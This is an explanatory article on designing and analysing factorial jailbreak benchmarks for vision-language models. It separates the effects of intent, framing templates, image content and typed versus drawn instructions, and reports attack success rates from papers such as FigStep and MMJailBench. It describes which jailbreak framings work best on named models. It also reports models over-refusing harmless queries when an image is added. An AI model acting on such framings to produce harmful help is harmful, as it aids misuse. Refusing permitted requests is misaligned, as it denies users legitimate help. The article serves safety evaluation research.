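# Factorial safety benchmarks for vision-language models: separating request, wording, image and delivery channel

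## What does a safety test of a vision-language model mix together?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text and answers in text. A user can send it a scanned contract, for example, and ask a question about the contract. (Papers also use the terms MLLM, for multimodal large language model, and LVLM, for large vision-language model.) Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers check that training with safety benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test requests. A factorial safety benchmark varies the request, its wording, the image and the channel that delivers the instruction, both separately and in combination, so that researchers can trace a failure to its source.

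*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual structure of a vision-language model. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model uses them together with the text to write the answer. The language model is usually an existing one whose safety training used only text, so it was an open question whether that training would still work when part of a request was in the picture.

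### Refusals, successes and judges

A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request, and the refusal rate is the share of responses that are refusals. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal and also counts as a fault. The attack success rate is the share of responses that give substantive help with something harmful.

Both rates depend on a judge, the person or model that scores each response, and judges vary a good deal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, used GPT-4 after comparing its verdicts with those of three engineers. Gong and colleagues read about 66,000 responses by hand. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, used Llama Guard, a model that labels responses as harmful or not. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a simpler method to identify refusals, matching each response against a list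 of stock refusal phrases.

An attack can fail because the model refuses, but also because it misreads the question, describes the picture or produces nonsense, so subtracting the attack success rate from 100% does not give the refusal rate. When Gong and colleagues typed harmful questions into six models, CogVLM had the lowest attack success rate, 8.2%. They read its answers and found that most were meaningless because the model had not understood the question, so the low rate was not evidence of good safety training. On the same requests in another form, its attack success rate was 87.0%.

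### Four ingredients of one request

Take a harmless question: will this bathroom cleaner damage marble?

The intent is what the user asks for, however they word it, which here is a fact about a cleaner and a stone. The framing is the wording around that intent. The user can ask outright or write a scene in which a character about to scrub her landlord's floor asks a neighbour the same thing. The image content is what the accompanying picture shows, such as the bottle or a beach, though there may be no picture. The delivery channel is how the instruction reaches the model. The user can type the question or upload an image with the question written on it.

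Image content and delivery channel are easy to confuse because both involve a picture. The label on a photographed bottle is text, but it counts as image content because it isn't the instruction. A typed instruction can come with or without an image, but a drawn one always comes with an image, even if it is only a blank background.

An overcautious model might refuse the marble question in some of these versions and answer it in others. The same four choices apply to a request with harmful intent, but the worrying outcome is then an answer rather than a refusal.

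### Equal scores, different causes

Most benchmarks consist of fixed prompt-image pairs, each with one intent, one framing, one picture and one channel. The score is the attack success rate over all the pairs. The table below uses invented numbers. Benchmarks A and B each contain 100 harmful requests, all typed, framed as fiction and paired with a photograph, but the stories and photographs differ between the two. The same model has an attack success rate of 40% on both. The first three columns give what the builders would have found if they had also run the versions they left out.

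| Invented attack success rates | Plain, no photograph | Fiction, no photograph | Plain, photograph | Fiction, photograph (the published score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Benchmark B | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The fictional wording accounts for the whole rise from 10% to 40% on benchmark A, and the photograph accounts for it on benchmark B. A developer who sees only the last column can't tell whether to train the model on fictional wording or on pictures, and would waste the effort half the time. The published score would also be the same if fiction and photograph each left the rate at 10% and only the two together raised it to 40%.

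### What the early benchmarks varied

The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 support a narrower conclusion than the one people often cite them for, that images weaken safety training. Exactly what they support depends on what else changed when the image did.

Liu and colleagues wrote 1,680 questions on 13 topics, made three images for each question, and tested 12 models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate was 41% with the typed question alone, 45% with a generated picture of the question's key phrase, and 72% with an image of the key phrase written out. The rate was also 72% when the picture and the written phrase were stacked in one image.

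The 31-point difference combines the effects of adding an image and rewording the question. Whenever Liu and colleagues attached an image, they also reworded the typed question to remove the key phrase, so the model had to get it from the image. Going from text alone to text with an image therefore changes whether there is an image, what it shows, how the typed question reads, and where the key phrase appears.

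Comparing the generated picture with the written phrase is cleaner because both come with the same reworded question, and the gap is still 26 points. I would not attribute all of that gap to weaker safety, because the model may have to guess what a picture shows, while a written phrase identifies its subject exactly, and this scoring counts a confused answer as safe.

On five of the 13 topics (politics, law, finance, health and government decisions), an answer counted as unsafe unless the model declined or added a disclaimer, and plain typed questions already had unsafe rates between 79% and 95%. Over the other eight topics, the average unsafe rate rises from 11% for typed questions to 16% with the generated picture and 55% with the written phrase. The overall averages therefore understate the jump for plainly harmful requests because they mix different intents.

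Of the comparisons in MM-SafetyBench, a small pilot comes closest to isolating the effect of image content. Liu and colleagues tested each of 300 harmful queries once with a relevant picture from a web search and once with an irrelevant picture chosen at random. With irrelevant pictures, LLaVA-1.5 had an attack success rate of 5.1% on illegal activity and 2.3% on hate speech. Relevant pictures raised these rates sharply. This is decent evidence, for one model on three topics, that what a picture shows can affect whether an attack succeeds.

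FigStep's headline result has the same bundling problem. Gong and colleagues tested six open models on 500 harmful questions and reported an average attack success rate of 44.8% for the plain typed question and 82.5% for their method. The method changes three things at once: it rewords the request in a structured form, moves it from the text channel into the image, and adds a typed text alongside.

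JailBreakV, by contrast, found that the kind of image hardly mattered. Luo and colleagues paired each of 5,000 jailbreak texts (texts built to get past a model's refusals) with four kinds of image: blank, random noise, an unrelated photograph, and a generated picture on the topic. Averaged over ten models, the attack success rates for the four kinds all fall between 54% and 58%. However, Luo and colleagues had selected those texts from about 90,000 for working on the largest number of text-only models, so the result is about wordings that already succeed without a picture. It doesn't conflict with the MM-SafetyBench pilot, where the queries mostly failed until a relevant picture was added.

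Comparing scores across papers does not settle the matter either. Luo and colleagues also ran the FigStep method on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and it succeeded 15.5% of the time. Gong and colleagues had reported 88.2% for the same method on the same model. The two papers used different question sets and judges. Gong and colleagues also counted a question as a success if any of five attempts worked, but that explains little of the gap, since a single attempt already gave 82% on a 50-question subset. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about relative safety rest on such apples-to-oranges comparisons.

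### Factors, levels and cells

The remedy comes from standard experimental design. A factor is something the experimenter varies, and a level is one of its values. The marble example has three factors with two levels each: framing (plain or fiction), photograph (absent or present) and channel (typed or drawn). A cell is one combination of levels, such as fiction, photograph present and typed. Crossing the factors means using every combination of their levels, which here gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells for a single intent.

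A benchmark of fixed instances tests each request with only one combination of wording, image and delivery channel, even if the instances are labelled. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels each test case with its risk scenario, the severity of the harm and how stealthily the text and the image convey it. Readers can usefully sort scores by these labels, but the severe and mild cases may also differ in ways that nobody labelled.

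A one-factor ablation changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the typed prompt stays the same while the instruction drawn in the image is either harmful or benign. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) send exactly the same text with and without a blank image. On three of the four commercially hosted models they tested, the blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions by 23 to 51 points. A benchmark that compares typed text alone with text plus a meaningful picture would count this shift as an effect of the picture's meaning.

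An ablation like this is strong evidence about the setting in which the researchers ran it. Its weakness is that the effect may be different, or even reversed, at another setting, and FigStep contains a good example. Besides the headline comparison, Gong and colleagues ran several partial versions of their method on 50 questions and three models. Four of these conditions nearly make up a crossing of framing with channel:

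| Attack success rate in FigStep's ablation | Plain wording, typed | Plain wording, drawn | Structured wording, typed | Structured wording, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 32% | 0% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 18% | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 4% | 0% | 82% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the effect of moving the question into the image depends on the wording. The move lowers the rate from 32% to 0% with the plain wording but raises it from 60% to 92% with the structured wording. A researcher who tested only one wording could run a sound ablation and still wrongly conclude that drawn instructions are safer in general, or less safe in general.

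The figures are rough, since each of the 50 questions is worth two points and CogVLM's low rates may again reflect incomprehension. The comparison also doesn't strictly change one factor at a time. The typed conditions have no image, so switching to drawn text also adds one, and the plain drawn question needs a short typed line to direct the model to it. But a gap between minus 32 and plus 32 points is hard to attribute to noise.

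Researchers can test for such reversals deliberately by using a fully crossed design. The test set in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) crosses three types of query, one of them safe, with eight image conditions, so the same grid shows both over-refusal and failures to refuse. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cross all four ingredients, which takes 16,320 test cases per model. Luo and colleagues had already crossed texts with pictures in their 20,000 cases, but each text combined an intent with a framing, so nobody can separate the effects of those two afterwards.

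The claim behind all this work is that a crossed benchmark should show which ingredient, or combination of ingredients, makes a model fail, whereas a fixed benchmark gives only its failure rate.

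## What can a crossed design attribute to each factor?

A crossed design attributes effects to factors by comparing cells. For example, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* gives refusal rates in four cells for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model received harmful and safe queries, each both without an image and with a picture of something harmful.

| Refusal rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No image | Harmful image | Change in points |
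|---|---|---|---|
| Safe query | 3.5% | 18.6% | +15.1 |
| Harmful query | 90.7% | 76.9% | −13.8 |

A simple effect is the change in outcome from switching one factor while all others stay at stated levels. Write Y(image, query) for the refusal rate in a cell, with 1 for the harmful level of a factor and 0 for its other level. The image has two simple effects:

- with a safe query, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 18.6 − 3.5 = +15.1 points
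- with a harmful query, Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = 76.9 − 90.7 = −13.8 points

A factor's main effect is the average of its simple effects over the levels of the other factors. An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the level of another.

- main effect of the image = ½ × (15.1 − 13.8) = about +0.7 points
- interaction = −13.8 − 15.1 = −28.9 points

When a harmful image is present, this model refuses more harmless questions and fewer harmful ones. Both changes are faults, but they cancel in the average, so the image's main effect on refusals is close to zero.

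The interaction is the same when calculated from the effect of the query. A harmful query raises the refusal rate by 87.2 points without an image and by 58.3 points with one, and the difference is again −28.9. So the model distinguishes harmful from safe queries less sharply when it also has the image. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but each cell holds about 472 responses. If those were independent, the 95% margin on each simple effect would be 4 or 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either effect.

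### The average depends on the mix

Averaging with equal weights is a convention. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the main effect for any set of weights. If w is the share of harmful queries, the image's main effect is

(1 − w) × 15.1 + w × (−13.8) = 15.1 − 28.9w

With 5% harmful queries the main effect is +13.7 points, and with 90% it is −10.9. It is zero at 52%, so the +0.7 mostly reflects that half the queries in the table are harmful. Zhao and Ding show that changing the weights always moves a main effect by the change in weight times the interaction. Without an interaction, the main effect is the same under every set of weights.

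The way a regression codes the factors can also determine the weights. Suppose a researcher fits a standard regression with both factors and their product. If she codes the levels as 0 and 1, the image coefficient is the image's simple effect for the query coded 0, which is +15.1 if that query is safe and −13.8 if it is harmful. If she codes them as −1 and +1 and doubles the coefficients, as is common, she gets the equal-weight main effect of +0.7, but the interaction is halved to −14.45. Readers need to know the coding to tell which of these "image effects" is in the table.

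Survey researchers face the same issue in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose attributes the researcher randomises. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the usual summary, the average marginal component effect, in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those other attributes. In a safety benchmark, the outcome would be harmful help instead of a choice, and the attribute might be framing. In a balanced 2×2 grid, this effect is the ordinary main effect.

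Because the definition averages over the other attributes, the number depends on their mix. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that a narrow confidence interval that contains zero shows only that a factor has a weak *marginal* effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a hundred times as many queries in the same half-and-half mix would give a much tighter interval around a main effect near zero, but the simple effects could still be 14 and 15 points in opposite directions. Conjoint researchers therefore estimate interactions separately. For instance, *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) compares the effect of a candidate's income between prominent and obscure candidates.

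The component effect also needs a reference level. Wang and colleagues use six framings, including academic, story and code, but none is a plain request. Their grid can therefore show how much more often the story framing works than the code framing, but not how much either adds to a plain request.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Log-odds are a reasonable alternative to percentage points. If a model refuses with probability p, the odds of refusal are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

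The harmful image raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.84 for safe queries, multiplying the odds by 6.3, and lowers them by 1.07 for harmful queries, dividing the odds by 2.9. The interaction is about −2.9, as strong as before. The main effect, which was almost zero in percentage points, is a moderate increase of 0.38 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. This is because the rise from 3.5% to 18.6% for safe queries is a much larger change in log-odds than the fall from 90.7% to 76.9% for harmful ones.

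On any other scale that keeps the four rates in the same order, the image's effect would still be positive for safe queries and negative for harmful ones, so the interaction would stay negative. The query's main effect would also keep its sign, since a harmful query raises refusals both with and without the image. The image's main effect, however, would turn negative on a scale that stretches the top of the range. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia Marques et al., 2014) gives the general rule that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 analysis, here the image's main effect, is always uninterpretable.

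Interactions in which no effect changes sign are more fragile. In the invented figures below, each model responds to harmful requests written in plain and fictional wording, with and without a photograph.

| Invented attack success rates | Plain | Fiction | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, no photograph | 1% | 10% | +9 | 11 |
| Model C, photograph | 10% | 55% | +45 | 11 |
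| Model D, no photograph | 1% | 10% | +9 | 11 |
| Model D, photograph | 46% | 55% | +9 | 1.4 |

Model C has an interaction of +36 percentage points but none in log-odds. Its rates start close to zero, where multiplying the odds by 11 adds only 9 points. The photograph raises the starting rate, so the same multiplication then adds 45 points. Model D has a large interaction in log-odds but none in percentage points.

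Ceilings have the same effect. Halving the odds of refusal lowers a 99% refusal rate to 98%, but lowers a 60% rate to 43%. Five of the ten models in the Qwen2.5-VL-7B study refuse more than 90% of harmful queries under every image condition, so small percentage-point changes in their refusal rates are weak evidence that images don't affect them. A narrow interval doesn't make this evidence stronger. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods*, floors and ceilings both pushed a real difference towards zero and narrowed its interval, and equivalence tests then favoured the conclusion that the groups were the same.

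The right scale depends on the question. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, so the researcher must specify how the two are related. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) tie the choice of scale to a decision. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in log-odds. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should mentor the on-site staff, so percentage points are the right scale for that purpose.

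An operator who wants fewer harmful answers should also use percentage points. A researcher who claims that fiction and photographs reinforce each other inside the model has to choose a scale for the model's underlying tendency to comply and defend that choice. When the right scale is unclear, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting the results on two or more, which takes almost no extra work for a benchmark. If a paper prints the rate in every cell, readers can convert the rates to log-odds themselves, except for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite.

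### When is an effect causal?

The statistical basis is potential outcomes. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) gives each unit one potential outcome for every combination of levels, defines the factorial effects for that unit, and only then averages over units. A patient in a drug trial takes only one combination, so researchers never observe her other outcomes, but a benchmark can send the same intent through every combination, each time in a fresh conversation. Researchers can then estimate an effect for each intent and report the median or the spread as well as the mean, although the randomness in a model's answers adds noise to each estimate.

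A causal reading requires that the experimenter set the levels and that everything else stay the same when a level changes. *MoCa* (2023) shows why the first condition matters. It estimated component effects for the moral and causal judgments of language models, using stories collected from earlier experiments instead of generating them at random, and it acknowledges that this selection may have biased its estimates.

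In the Qwen2.5-VL-7B table, the switch from no image to a harmful image fails the second condition because it changes both whether there is a picture and what the picture shows. The study's cells with an ordinary photograph separate these two changes.

| Refusal rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe query | 3.5% | 18.4% | 18.6% |
| Harmful query | 90.7% | 90.9% | 76.9% |

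The two simple effects have different causes, although they looked equal and opposite. Almost all of the rise for safe queries comes from adding any photograph, while the whole fall for harmful queries comes from the harmful content, because an ordinary photograph makes no difference to them. With the ordinary photograph as the baseline, the main effect of harmful content is −6.9 points and the interaction is −14.2, half its earlier size.

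The query factor also changes several things at once. The safe queries are unrelated questions, not harmless versions of the harmful ones, and the judge scores them with a different prompt. The 87.2-point difference between harmful and safe queries is therefore not the effect of harmful intent alone.

The selection of intents doesn't explain the drop in the refusal rate to 76.9%. The researchers kept only intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This favours high refusal rates in the no-image cell, so a lower rate in any other cell could be regression to the mean. But the cell with an ordinary photograph played no part in the selection, and its refusal rate is 90.9%.

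Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, turned the second condition into a rule. They kept the harmful instruction identical to the byte, measured several properties of each image before testing, and attributed a difference to a single property only if no other measured property had changed. They labelled every other difference "jointly attributed". Five comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, but only one met the rule.

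The rule covers only the factors the researchers chose to measure. On Gemma-3-4B, attack success rates were 60% and 41% for two sets of images that also differed in padding and borders, a difference nobody had planned as a factor. The figures come from a single answer per prompt, but this 19-point gap from a layout detail is larger than the 12-point effect that met the rule.

A level can also be too narrow to support a claim about the category it is named after. Wang and colleagues represent each of their six framings by a single template, so the 43,520 responses per framing (of 261,120 in total) are evidence about only that template. If stories beat academic requests, more responses to the same templates can't show whether models are weak against fiction in general or this particular story template is effective.

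### Why the number of intents matters more than the number of responses

Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a name from a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Experimenters would show a few dozen words to a few dozen people, then treat the people as a sample from a population but the words as the whole language. A result could then be statistically significant but hold only for those words. According to *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999), Clark's critique had a profound effect on how researchers in language and memory analysed such experiments.

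In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and analyzed them with two tests, one that allows for variation only between people and one that allows for variation only between words. In extreme cases, either test used alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a nominal 5% rate would become 50% or more.

In a safety benchmark, the intents take the place of the words. Wang and colleagues collect 60 responses per intent from each model, which makes 16,320 responses from 272 intents. Responses to the same intent tend to agree, because some requests are easy to refuse however the user words them. If ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same intent and m is the number of responses per intent, then n responses carry about as much information about the overall rate as

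n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take ρ = 0.3, an invented value. The 16,320 responses are then worth about 870. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin is 3.3 points, where a calculation that ignored the clustering would give 0.8. Ten times as many responses to the same intents would raise the equivalent number only to about 900, a very poor return on the computing bill. Twice as many intents would raise it to about 1,750.

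Crossing helps with comparisons between conditions because every intent appears in every cell, so an intent's general difficulty cancels when researchers subtract one cell from another. The effect of a condition may still differ between intents. For example, fictional wording might work for fraud but fail for weapons, and only testing more intents can reduce the uncertainty from that. Chen and colleagues correctly account for this by averaging three answers per prompt and then comparing conditions within each of 313 prompts, so their sample size is 313, not 939. Their design could detect effects of roughly 6 to 10 points. They calculate that a new study would need 830 prompts to have a good chance of detecting a 6-point effect.

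The safe-query row for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a milder version of the problem. Its 472 queries per cell come from a pool of 200, so some questions appear several times. If the repeats added no information, the margin of error on the 15.1-point effect would be about 6 points, so the interval would still be far from zero.

A mixed-effects logistic model puts this clustering into the analysis. With framing F and image V coded 0 or 1, the model for prompt i is

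log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁F + β₂V + β₃FV + uᵢ

Here "prompt" means the underlying request, before any framing. The β terms are the same for all prompts. The random intercept uᵢ adjusts for how easily prompt i succeeds. The model treats these intercepts as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data.

In a model with only random intercepts, framing shifts the log-odds of every prompt equally. If the true shift differs between prompts, the interval around β₁ will usually be too narrow, and the analyst should add a random slope, which lets the effect of F vary by prompt. Templates can also have their own random term if each framing has several templates. With one template per framing, the data contain no information about how much templates vary. Fitting the model also doesn't make a convenience sample of intents representative, because the intervals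 extend only to further requests of the kind the benchmark's builders chose.

The coefficients are in log-odds, but researchers can report effects on another scale. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) fits a logistic model and defines its causal effects as differences in predicted probability, averaged over combinations of the other factors. The average can weight all combinations equally or by their frequency in the sample, so the researcher again has to choose the mix.

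### What share of the failure is due to framing?

Developers would often like a percentage for each factor. Analysis of variance provides one kind. In a balanced design, where every cell holds the same number of responses, the variance that belongs to a factor is the average squared distance between its level means and the grand mean, and dividing by the total variance gives the factor's share. In a 2×2 table with main effects A and B and interaction I, the variance of the four cell rates splits exactly:

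total = A²/4 + B²/4 + I²/16

In the first Qwen2.5-VL-7B table, the query accounts for 96.2% of this variance, the interaction for 3.8%, and the image for less than 0.01%. These shares are correct but misleading, because the image shifts refusals by 14 or 15 points for either kind of query. The shifts go in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel in the image's main effect and count almost entirely toward the interaction.

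A factor's share also depends on whether the denominator is the variance among cell rates or among individual responses. Each response is either a refusal or not, so responses vary within cells as well as between them. The query accounts for 53% of the variance among responses. Shares also depend on the choice of levels, and adding one extreme template raises the share for framing. Wang and colleagues instead report the range of success rates across each factor's levels. A range tends to widen when a factor has more levels, which can make six framings look more influential than two delivery channels.

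The claim that framing causes x% of the failure is stronger than a claim about its share of the variance, because it divides a particular rise in the attack success rate between its causes. When the factors interact, there is no unique way to divide that rise. In the ablation by Gong and colleagues, structured wording and drawn text together raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 60 points, from 32% to 92%. If the wording changes first, it adds 28 points and the drawing then adds 32. If the drawing comes first, it lowers the rate by 32 points and the wording then adds 92. The wording therefore accounts for either 47% or 153% of the rise, depending on which change the analyst chooses to count first.

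Shapley-type division, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. With two factors there are two orders:

- wording: ½ × (28 + 92) = 60 points, or 100% of the rise
- drawing: ½ × (32 − 32) = 0 points, or 0% of the rise

The method guarantees that the parts add up to the total, that a factor which never changes anything gets zero, and that factors with identical contributions get equal parts. These properties are useful for dividing up a total, but they require the analyst to fix a starting cell, a finishing cell and a scale, and to give every order of changing the factors the same weight. With two factors, the result is the equal-weight main effect, which splits the interaction evenly between them. Drawing gets 0% here because its two simple effects cancel.

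A Shapley share also does not predict how much a fix would lower the attack success rate. In the earlier invented example, the rate rises from 10% to 40% only when fictional wording and a photograph are combined, so each factor gets a share of 15 of the 30 percentage points. But a developer who made the model immune to fictional wording would remove all 30.

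## How much do the underlying request and its wording matter?

The most detailed evidence about intent and framing in vision-language models comes from MMJailBench, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. It crosses 272 harmful intents with six framings, five image conditions and two delivery channels, for a total of 16,320 cases. Sixteen models answered every case once, giving 261,120 responses.

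Wang and colleagues drew the intents from earlier benchmarks and AI companies' usage policies, removed near-duplicates, and sorted the rest into nine harm domains, from sexual content (17 intents) to violence (48). Each of the six framings is a fixed template with a gap for the intent. The framings are an academic analysis, a simulated system role, a fictional story, code, a structure to complete, and a "safety paradox", which presents the request as serving safety. The images in all five conditions show something relevant to the request, such as a workplace or an identity card.

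GPT-5 scored every response from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 1, partial or high-level information scores 3, actionable help scores 4, and detailed operational guidance scores 5. Only scores of 4 and 5 count as successful attacks, so a partial or high-level answer counts the same as a refusal.

### Differences between models, requests and wordings

Average attack success rates range from 2.17% for GPT-5, which is also the judge, to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V (78.1% if all its responses are pooled). Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. MMJailBench includes Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.5, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) already tests Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.6. The rates for individual models are therefore partly out of date, but the problems of interpretation below apply to any set of models.

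The harm domain also matters. Pooled over all 16 models, attacks succeeded in 57% of cases on cyber abuse and 27% on sexual content. Rates also vary within a domain. In regulated advice, the rate is 27% for unlicensed medical and legal advice but 42% for high-risk financial advice. Individual intents differ far more, with a gap of 88 percentage points between the most and least successful intents for Gemma 3 12B.

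None of this shows which part of a request a model reacts to, because the underlying request combines a topic, an action and a level of detail. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of text-only agents, separates the three. It tests all eight combinations of keeping or changing each part, replacing the topic and action with neutral phrases and removing the specific detail. The method doesn't work for every request, since only 147 of the study's 296 harmful requests had three separable parts.

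For framing, the table below gives the average over the 16 models, calculated from the published rates, and three contrasting profiles.

| Attack success rate | Story | Structured | Academic | Code | Safety paradox | System role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 64% | 60% | 57% | 37% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98% | 92% | 86% | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 55% | 47% | 36% | 41% | 20% | 51% |
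| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 32% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

On average, the strongest and weakest framings are 41 points apart. Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case, helping almost every time with one template but in fewer than one case in five with another.

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is less sensitive to wording, and the wordings rank differently on it. The system role is the least effective on average but the second most effective on this model. Switching between typed and drawn instructions affects this model more than wording does, moving its rate by 50.5 points.

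Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed only 9% of the time on average, but 32% of the time with the structured template, which accounts for 60% of the successes. The model's developer would learn more from the template's rate than from the average.

The story template is the most effective for eight models, the structured template for five and the academic template for three. A ranking of templates from one model would therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on another.

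### Is framing the dominant factor?

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing is the dominant source of variation. They compare the factors by range. For Gemma 3 12B, the range is 79 points across framings, 13.6 across channels and 7 across image conditions.

On that measure, the claim is false if intent counts as a factor, because the range for intent exceeds the range for framing in 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions are InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

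But ranges don't establish that intent matters more, either. If a model answered every case by tossing a fair coin, no factor would have any effect. Yet the highest and lowest of the 272 intent rates, each based on 60 tosses, would typically be about 37 points apart, while the six framing rates, each based on 2,720 tosses, would typically span 2 or 3 points. The observed ranges for intent mostly exceed 70 points, so there are real differences between requests, but some of each range is noise, which adds very little to the framing figures.

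Grouping the 272 intents into the nine harm domains reverses the result, and framing then has the larger range in 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions are now Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-Plus. The same responses therefore support either ranking, depending on how finely the analyst divides the requests.

The claim is better supported among the three contextual factors (framing, image condition and channel). Framing has the largest range in 15 of 16 models, and chance can't explain gaps of this size. But the size of its lead depends on which levels Wang and colleagues chose. Without the system-role template, the range for framing would fall from 88 to 51 points on InternVL3-8B and from 91 to 56 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image conditions were unlikely to contain such an outlier, because the range compares relevant pictures only with each other, not with an irrelevant picture or no picture.

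### The same results as shares of variance

Variance shares use every level of a factor, not just the two extremes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) already applies them to a safety benchmark, to separate disagreement between judges from differences between prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report variance shares, but the steps below calculate them for Gemma 3 12B from their published rates.

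1. The average of the six framing rates is 67.8%, or 0.678.
2. Each response is a success or a failure, so the variance among responses is 0.678 × (1 − 0.678) = 0.218.
3. The six framing rates lie 18.6, −48.9, 30.2, 6.3, 24.4 and −30.7 points from the average. The mean of their squares is 871, which is 0.0871 when the rates are written as proportions.
4. Framing's share is 0.0871 / 0.218, or about 40%.

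The two channel rates differ by 13.6 points, so each lies 6.8 points from the average. The share for channel is 0.068² / 0.218, or about 2%. The same calculation for the five image conditions gives 0.2%. The harm domains contain different numbers of intents, so each domain's squared distance must be weighted by its number of intents.

| Share of response variance (arithmetic) | Framing | Channel | Image condition | Harm domain |
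|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | 7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 6% | 26% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 3% | 0.3% | 6% |

Across the 16 models, framing's share runs from 2% to 46%, with a median of about 20%. Framing has the largest share of the three contextual factors in 14 models. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 is an exception by both share and range, while Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception only by share. In Qwen3-VL-8B, framing has a slightly larger range than channel (15.6 against 14.4 points) but a smaller share, because both channel rates lie at the ends of their range, while several framing rates lie closer to the average.

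Intent's share can't be calculated this way, because Wang and colleagues publish rates for domains but not for each intent on each model, but it can be given upper and lower limits. Differences between domains are part of the differences between intents, so intent's share is at least as large as the domain's. In a balanced crossing, the shares of the separate factors can't add up to more than 100%. For Gemma 3 12B, intent therefore accounts for between 7% and 58% of the variance, compared with 40% for framing.

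These limits show that the request matters more than the wording in two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-Plus, where the domain alone accounts for more variance than framing (6% against 2%, and 14% against 7%). For the other 14 models, the published rates don't show which matters more. A table of success rates by intent and model would resolve this without requiring new responses.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which used a different design, also found large differences between individual prompts. It fitted a mixed-effects logistic model to attacks on several multimodal models. After allowing for model, modality, attack strategy and scenario, it estimated a standard deviation of 1.92 log-odds between prompts, which means that the odds of success differ by a factor of about 7 between two prompts one standard deviation apart. This supports the claim that a benchmark needs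 many requests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of intent, because two prompts can differ in wording as well as in what they ask for.

Across all 261,120 MMJailBench responses, differences between models account for about 18% of the variance, and the average effect of framing accounts for about 10%. Another 8% comes from the interaction between model and framing, because some templates work unusually well or badly on particular models. Nearly half of the framing effect is therefore specific to the model, which is a good reason for developers to test their own model instead of relying on an average over a panel.

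### What a plain request would add

MMJailBench allows sound comparisons between its six framings, but it has no plain framing, so it can't show whether any of the six weakens a model's safety training. Gemma 3 12B gave harmful help in 98% of the story cases. If it would also have helped with 90% of the same requests in plain words, the story framing would add little, and the developer should worry about the plain requests. If the plain rate were 10%, the story framing would account for most of the harmful help.

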